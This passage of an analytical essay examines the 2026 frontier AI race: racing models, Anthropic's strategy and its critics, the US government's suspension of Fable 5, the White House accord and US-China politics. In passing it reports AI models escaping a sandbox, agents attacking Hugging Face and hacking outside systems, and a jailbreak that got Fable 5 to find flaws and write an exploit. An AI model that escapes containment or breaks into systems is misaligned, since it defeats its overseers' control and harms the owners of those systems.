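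Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins. A large μ means that ability mostly decides the race, so cutting corners gains little.

Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

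*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second-best team. The second team can win only by being at least Δ less safe than the leader, which would give it an expected value of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to give up once the leader has cut its own safety to

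*s* = Δ/*e*.

When *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the chance rises to 95%.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster in four cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
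| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, it is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to gamble, while a team that doesn't know its position has no particular reason to. More information is worse in every row except the last, where capability matters little and enmity is low, and teams are safer knowing about each other than knowing only about themselves.

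Disclosures look reckless under the model. When a chief executive announces that the leading companies are only a few months apart, he tells each of them that its lead is small. OpenAI's perplexity scores give them the same kind of information more precisely. However, Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that teams may need to reach an agreement.

### Does the model fit AI in 2026?

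In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because people didn't know how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers now compare their models on public tests, and METR has published estimates of Anthropic's internal progress. Frontier AI has therefore moved towards the more dangerous columns of the table, though companies still hide much of what they know.

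The acceleration METR found could make the race in the model either more or less dangerous. A company five points behind on Epoch's index would reach the leader's current score in a little over four months if it improved by 14 points a year, and in about two months if it improved by 29. If every developer has accelerated, a given lead in points now amounts to less time. But METR's main estimate covers only Anthropic. If Anthropic gained 29 points in a year and a rival gained 14, Anthropic's five-point lead would grow to 20, and it would have more room to be careful. These calculations treat Anthropic's version of the index as equivalent to Epoch's.

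The acceleration also conflicts with the model, in which each team has a fixed capability and chooses its safety level once. An AI developer can use today's AI system to build a better one next year, and can change its safety practices at any time. The model also treats teams' capabilities as independent, but AI companies buy similar chips, hire each other's staff and read each other's research.

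In the model, each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount, but in practice the reduction varies. If a six-week training delay slows progress by only two or three days, a company that skips it gains little, which is like having a large μ. A 60-day wait for every new model would slow progress much more, so companies would be more tempted to skip it.

The assumption that only the first team matters is also doubtful. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face caused harm even though their developer had not won any race. The assumption will become more realistic if recursive self-improvement lets a small lead grow quickly.

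Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams can use information only to decide how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to detect cheating and respond.

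How a company discloses its progress therefore matters more than whether it does. If a company boasts that it is close to superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to hurry and no way to hold it to a limit, whereas an evaluator's report that the company has stayed within an agreed limit gives them a reason to do the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks openly.

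### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei thinks competition can make AI safer. He says other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety methods once it publishes them, responsible practices attract talented staff, and detailed reports on risk help society oversee the industry. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because companies can improve one another's behaviour without anyone directing them. His main example is pressure from recruits, but he sees similar pressure from customers and the media.

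This kind of competition works best for practices that don't slow a company down much. A company can let a few evaluators into its offices and still release its next model on time. If it matched a rival's six-month delay, it might lose customers to a third company that didn't. The market also rewards only what outsiders can see, so it may encourage companies to publish safety reports more than to abandon dangerous lines of research.

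Since Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and encouraging its rivals to run both. This might be worthwhile if Anthropic's standards were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "still woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can race to the top from second place. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei confirms that the strategy still works from there, though less powerfully.

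Mowshowitz has a smaller worry that job candidates might praise a safety practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, and that the companies they turn down might then overestimate how much the candidates care about it. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

The value of leading depends on how Anthropic would use its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) thinks the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If the research needed a year, Anthropic would have to either continue before it was ready or let its rivals overtake it. CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, so the race to the top may be real but insufficient.

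Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered the morality of this argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He was unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because others would build it less safely, but he was confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*". A company in a prisoner's dilemma may have little choice about racing, but it can still campaign for rules that would change the incentives.

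### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet is racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

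The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, led the effort. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signatories "a rare coalition", and their views do differ widely. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. Soares signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

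The coalition was this broad partly because the statement doesn't propose a policy. Verdon and the founder of PauseAI could both reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" while wanting opposite things from governments. A few signatories have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs River AI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which benefits when developers use open models instead of Anthropic's. Most of the people listed are academics and campaigners with no obvious stake in a rival.

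In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports three more specific charges from the center. The center said that Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, abandoned in February its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The second charge is accurate, and Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill offers some support for the third. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's outline a month later left most state law alone and was a considerable improvement.

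The statement's central charge is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. This doesn't prove that the company is insincere, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a company that fears the technology has reason to race. The statement also doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. The organisers said the rivals were racing too, and singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

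A direct reply from Anthropic is hard to find, but *Part 2*, published twelve days later, addressed the main accusation. Amodei denied that the race to the top is an attempt to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one. His denial describes what he intends, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection that rivals will hurry anyway if Anthropic stays in front.

### The case for prohibition

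Andrea Miotti, who signed the statement and runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks governments should ban superintelligence instead of relying on companies to pace themselves. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges them to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". If losing control of superintelligence could cause human extinction, as ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* warns, there might be no chance to learn from the mistake.

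Miotti also doubts that companies can be trusted to enforce their own limits. Miotti and Tolga Bilge's post *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) describes how OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. Reports followed about a week later that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed such dangers.

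A ban could solve the prisoner's dilemma without requiring trust. Suppose the penalty for racing were 3. Racing would then be worth 2 instead of 5 against a company that paces, and −1 instead of 2 against one that races. Pacing would be better in both cases. The penalties would have to be large and likely, because a fine of 3 with only a 10% chance of being imposed would cost a company 0.3 on average, too little to make pacing the better choice.

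Enforcing a ban would therefore require much of the same monitoring as pacing. Legislators would also have to define superintelligence precisely enough to stop a company before it built it, and a developer could claim that its newest system fell just short. A ban in one country would not bind companies elsewhere, which is one reason Amodei opposes stopping. But developers could still improve and sell less capable AI under a ban on superintelligence, so Amodei's argument that a halt would sacrifice AI's benefits is weaker against Miotti's proposal than against a complete pause.

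Some legislators support a ban on superintelligent AI. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). City AM reported that the British politician Darren Jones preferred an international treaty for "safe and regulated development". A treaty would deal better with foreign competitors but take longer to negotiate than a national law.

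### Did one company's warning change another's schedule?

The clearest case of one company influencing another came in September. About a day after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman called them a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei's essay very probably prompted the announcement, since Altman was responding directly to Amodei and promised the same measure. Musk also replied that "Dario is right", but he made no commitment for xAI.

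Altman's promise is only modest evidence for the race to the top. He said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, so it might have invited evaluators later anyway. The agreements it signed in November gave evaluators less access than he had promised. And admitting them didn't require OpenAI to postpone a model.

OpenAI did slow its training, but reportedly because of a security incident at the company rather than a warning from Anthropic. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Amodei's essay appeared more than three weeks later, so it can't have caused that pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, places the delay of OpenAI's most powerful models in September, which may be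 a separate pause, but also attributes it to a model that got around security safeguards.

Other developers may also have had their own reasons to slow down that summer. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the frontier in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though the companies had no formal agreement. The White House was then planning to vet frontier models before release, and Hassabis had proposed an industry body to test them. If several companies slowed because they expected the same government checks, they would have slowed together without influencing one another.

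The essays of 30 November are even weaker evidence of influence. Altman and Brockman published theirs a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, but OpenAI had released the perplexity scores behind its proposal eight days earlier, so it had probably been preparing for some time. Anthropic's delay had also begun before Amodei announced it. The earlier pause by OpenAI, a leading rival, may have made it easier for Amodei to slow down, but he gave security and alignment as his main reasons.

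There is even less evidence that a warning made a competitor hurry. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI pursues self-improvement to stay at the frontier, but that shows a response to rivals' capabilities rather than their warnings. Rivals can test each other's products and interview each other's staff, so they may learn little from an essay. Details about unreleased models would be more likely to change their plans, and Anthropic removed that kind of information from METR's public report.

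To show that a warning changed a schedule, researchers would need to know what a company had planned beforehand and why it changed its plans. Release dates alone can't show this, because a model may be late for technical reasons the company never mentions. Embedded evaluators could compare a company's training plans before and after a rival's announcement, if their agreements let them publish the results. The consumers suing four developers over the alleged slowdown could obtain internal messages about the timing if a court lets their case proceed.

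## How Washington answered

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release. These actions directly changed both developers' schedules, whereas it is hard to show that one developer's warning changed another's. The government's main worry was that AI could help people break into computers. When the developers asked in September to slow the whole field down, President Donald Trump called the fears behind the request a hoax.

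### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier developers. A company that joined would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which were powerful enough to qualify.

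One clause barred using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump had been wary of anything that looked like regulation. The White House had invited AI executives to watch him sign a nearly identical order in late May and then abruptly postponed the signing, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

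*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the main change from the draft to the final order was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. A developer that released a major model every three months would have one under review for about 120 days a year, instead of about 360. Customers could wait less than the full 30 days for each model, because the company can run its own final tests during the review. The post describes the order as a win for officials who worried about safety and a loss for those who, like David Sacks, wanted AI to advance quickly.

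The order covered only part of what developers had warned about. A model that could automate AI research but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 went only to trusted organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

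Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These were the company's own tests of its own product, but other laboratories could check them.

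Anthropic, the developer best known for its warnings, was now arguing that the government had exaggerated a danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. The company still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

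Anthropic was therefore defending such a power in principle while losing money because of it. This is some evidence that it meant what it had told legislators, though a law with clear criteria would also have protected the company from an order like this one. Anthropic had been less willing to accept officials' judgment without a law. One official told Axios that the administration had asked the company to pause the release but could not persuade it, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

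The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for joint research.

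The company had strong commercial reasons to settle with the government. It was preparing to sell shares after a funding round valued it at $965 billion, as Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Investors would be wary of a company whose main products the government could switch off at any time.

Some observers doubted that security was the government's real reason. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). But hostility to Anthropic can't explain why officials asked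 OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 later that month. OpenAI released the model to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the government had approved a broad launch.

### A licence in all but name

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, thinks these steps together amount to a licensing system, in which the government decides what standard a model must meet, who can use it first and when the public can have it. Joining the framework is officially voluntary, but every developer has seen the government impose controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. After those controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), which suggests that the office did more than give advice.

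The center is a progressive think tank, but people with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

The comparison with licensing is imperfect because licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) found it unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model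 before an election and denying it to the other.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework, as Allen explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). A week later, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information.

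The legal basis was also doubtful. Just Security argued that the administration could not create a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that this rule fits AI poorly. Fable 5's users see only its answers, and the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access to information doesn't count as receiving it. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. Anthropic complied anyway, so the directive took effect even though it might not have survived in court.

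### Fast but unprepared

The directive arrived three days after Anthropic released the models, so the claim that governments can't keep up with AI is too broad. Officials can act quickly when they already have the legal power. Even the framework took only about four months from the Mythos announcement. On Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, the best models would have gained about 5 points in that time, compared with 21 during the 18 months that most of the SAFE AI Act would take to come into force.

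The government was short of expertise. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", according to PYMNTS. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system". Khan worked for Trump's predecessor, but the events of June fit his criticism. If Anthropic's tests are right, officials withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people because of an ability that older models already had. A regulator with its own testers could have compared the models before acting.

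The framework also focuses on the weeks before release, although companies use new models for their own research long before that. Developers may ask the government to assess a model during development, but they don't have to.

The June events support a narrower claim than the one developers usually make. The executive branch can stop a product within days but may not know which product to stop. Congress could fund the necessary experts and set clear criteria, but it moves much more slowly.

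### "Hoax"

Trump rejected a slowdown within about two days of Amodei's September essay. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

On 14 September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. Trump told him that the fears about AI were a "hoax", as Compton reported in *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit* (2026). Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, saw the call as part of an increasingly clear rejection of AI "doomerism", a dismissive word for the belief that AI is likely to end in disaster. Four days earlier, Huang had argued at another conference that the industry was creating a problem to create demand.

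Trump also said that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and that attempts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quoted him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". In *I am the Hoax Buster*, whose title quotes Trump's name for himself, Basu (2026) concluded that Trump had made the debate starkly personal.

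The guardrail claim has a reasonable version, since presidents do have emergency powers over AI and the Commerce Department had used one that summer. But a president's judgment is hard to assess in advance and lasts only as long as the president stays in office. The June directive also makes it hard to believe that the whole administration considered AI's risks a hoax. Officials may have believed the warnings about hacking but doubted those about superintelligence, because only hacking could be demonstrated to them.

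### The case for pressing ahead

The administration's argument that new rules would hold back innovation doesn't depend on the word "hoax". In the June order, Trump attributed America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists steps he had taken to reduce such burdens, including a December 2025 order against "inconsistent and costly" compliance with different state laws. A start-up that had to write separate safety reports for ten states, for example, might spend more on lawyers than on testing.

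Officials also argued that the law already makes people responsible for harm. The June order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and Sacks thought product liability would make companies careful. This argument is a good answer to ordinary misuse, since a hacker who uses Claude has committed the same crime as one who doesn't. It is weaker for disasters that no lawsuit could repair or attacks that no person intended. In June, the Commerce Department evidently didn't think liability was enough, because it acted before anyone had shown that Fable 5 had caused harm.

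Delaying a model's release can also do harm. The June order called for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Suppose a new model could find 50 serious flaws a month in hospital software. If a review kept it from hospitals for two months, 100 flaws would stay open longer than necessary. The government can reduce this harm by letting defenders use a model before the public does, which is one reason the order includes trusted partners.

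Trump also expected large economic benefits. He said AI companies would make "massive contributions to communities" that accepted data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*. If whoever wins with AI wins, as he claimed, any delay would put the United States at a strategic disadvantage unless foreign rivals slowed down too.

These are serious reasons to avoid a badly designed rule, but they don't show that AI is safe, and most concern finished models. Amodei and Pachocki were more worried that developers would lose control of systems while building them, and giving hospitals better tools sooner would not reduce that danger.

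### A memo about shrimp

Some of Trump's allies attacked Amodei instead of his argument. A memo that circulated in the White House in late September linked him to effective altruism, a movement that tries to make charity do as much good as possible and has long funded research on AI risk. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser who didn't work for the White House wrote the memo.

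The memo accuses the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The mention of shrimp refers to some members' interest in whether the animals can suffer. The memo names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. Dario Amodei has insisted he isn't a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei has said she doesn't identify with the term.

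Anthropic does have ties to people in effective altruism. Those ties matter to whether an evaluator is independent, as with the money that SE Gyges traced to METR. But even if every accusation in the memo were true, it would not change the evidence on whether AI is accelerating or whether OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The memo is better evidence of how the president's allies wanted voters and officials to see the debate. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was an easy target because of his politics as well as his focus on safety. One senior official said White House staff had earlier advised against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". Criticism also came from a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous".

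### A "morally binding" accord

Five days after Axios reported on the memo, Amodei signed a safety agreement at the White House. Trump announced it on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

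The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models. Companies should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure their models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and see that the company acts on what they find.

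*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee could be useful because employees who report directly to independent directors would be harder to ignore. But directors also have a duty to a company that may lose money if it waits.

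Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord creates no legal duties, and TechSpot found no mention of penalties. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret. An auditor who read a company's documents for two days a year might satisfy the accord, whereas Amodei had asked for evaluators to have access similar to an employee's. The four layers do not limit how fast a company can improve its models.

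Observers can infer little about what a company believes from its signature on the agreement. Amodei, who had spent the year warning about AI, signed it, but so did Huang, who had suggested that the industry was manufacturing fear.

Amodei and Sacks also disagreed about what the pledge meant. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which suggested that Washington had little left to do. The text supports both readings, since the signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law but committed to them regardless. *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want* (Aronoff, 2026) took a harsher view, summed up in its title. That view goes too far, because the companies publicly accepted outside checks and critics can now hold them to that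 promise.

### Congress

Members of Congress had more reason to act than before, but they did not agree on what to do. Several senators wrote to the administration over the summer to ask about its secret framework. Conner urged Congress to hold hearings and to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. Under the proposal, the government would have to disclose any restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

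Lawmakers had also introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner described as early attempts to deal with these problems. Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act and the later MONITOR Act. Curi and Caputo wrote in September that AI safety had become a bipartisan concern, though the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, stood behind Trump at the White House meeting on 29 September. Trump asked Congress that day for a law making "Super Intelligence" the official name for AI.

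That draft closely resembles Amodei's requests, but the same ideas could have come from the hacking incidents alone. Conner, for example, supported new safeguards because of both the attacks by AI models and Trump's use of his power over developers. A lawmaker could share both concerns without believing anything Amodei had written about superintelligence.

### What had changed by December

By early December the developers had received weaker versions of some of their requests and nothing on the most ambitious one.

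| What developers asked for | What the federal government had done |
|---|---|
| Compulsory outside tests before release | Set up voluntary tests of cyber abilities, under rules it kept secret |
| A legal power to block dangerous models | Passed no new law, but used export controls against two Anthropic models |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Secured a voluntary promise of outside audits |
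| Coordinated limits on speed | Rejected a slowdown and refused an antitrust waiver |

The June order is the response most likely to have resulted from a warning, because the process behind it began with Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. Unlike an essay about superintelligence, the announcement described a working model with an ability that officials could test. It also served as publicity for a product. The withdrawal of Fable 5 had a different cause, since it followed Amazon's report and Anthropic opposed it.

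The accord is harder to explain because the warnings, recent incidents and public distrust all pushed toward it, and the timing can't show how much each contributed. Trump announced it 17 days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, and it includes outside evaluation. It also refers directly to the problem of models reaching systems they were not supposed to, cases of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed. Zuckerberg said the accord's purpose was to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy, which was a useful message before the midterm elections.

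The accord had at least one visible effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. But the accord may only have helped bring about those agreements, because Altman had promised to admit evaluators two weeks before it.

Amodei's warnings also brought him enemies, and the memo links the hostility to his views on AI more directly than any document links the accord to his essay. But Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon had begun in February over military uses of Claude, so he would probably have had enemies in the administration anyway. Protect Democracy's lawsuit may eventually provide better evidence about the June order. If a court makes the administration release its records, they could show which warnings officials read and which they ignored while writing the framework.

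## How the warnings are read between the United States and China

Trump objected that a slowdown would help China, and Amodei shares part of that worry. In his September essay, Amodei asks American developers to slow down and Washington to keep Chinese developers from catching up while they do. An American reader could see a chief executive requesting limits on his own company, while a Chinese official could see a plan to keep China behind the United States.

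### "Limited by the lead"

Anthropic wanted to keep advanced chips out of China well before it wanted to pace frontier AI development. In December, Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. A month later, at Davos, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China with giving North Korea nuclear weapons, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies already had far more computing power and mainly needed to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

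For this reason, Anthropic has also refused since September 2025 to serve businesses majority-owned by Chinese entities, anywhere in the world. Chhabra said no other frontier developer had gone that far. The lost sales are some evidence that Anthropic means what it says about China, although chip controls would also hold back its competitors.

In September 2026 Amodei linked chip controls to the pace of AI development. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes his central condition, that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. By this reasoning, chip controls make a slowdown possible. If American developers are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind, and if the controls stretch the lead to a year, they can spend a year.

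He therefore asked Washington to stop China from buying powerful chips and the equipment to make them. He also wanted it to act against smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Shultz considers distillation a commercial problem for Anthropic rather than a threat to national security. It could be both, since a copied ability to write software exploits would be as useful to an army as to a competitor.

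*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes in full Amodei's two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. The first was that Chinese projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". The second was that even if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the military argument skips several steps. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained units to build and use drones, and it may lead in some of these while trailing in others. A gap in AI matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, which moving up one place on a table of test scores would not do. The gap would be dangerous if, for example, Chinese AI could break into American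 weapons and American AI could neither detect nor repair the damage.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei's two reasons cover both possibilities.

The claim about alignment has less support. Shultz points out that Amodei offered no evidence that people in China care less about losing control of AI. Some have said publicly that they do care. In March 2024 Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two prominent computer scientists at Tsinghua University, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other Western researchers in a statement from Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the same voluntary safety commitments as Anthropic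 and OpenAI. Such promises are easy to make, so they don't prove that Chinese developers are careful. But the attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to argue that American developers were carefully preventing these risks either.

### Why Beijing might refuse

China has little reason to accept a slowdown that keeps it behind. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that it will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Amodei's argument that the leading country could dominate the other militarily supports their view, because a Chinese official who believed it would have the same reason to refuse second place as an American one.

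Suppose China is six months behind the United States in AI and expects to catch up within three years. A joint slowdown that left chip controls in place would lower the risk of disaster, but China would give up most of its hope of catching up. Beijing would accept only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than lasting American superiority and trusted the United States not to use the slowdown to pull further ahead.

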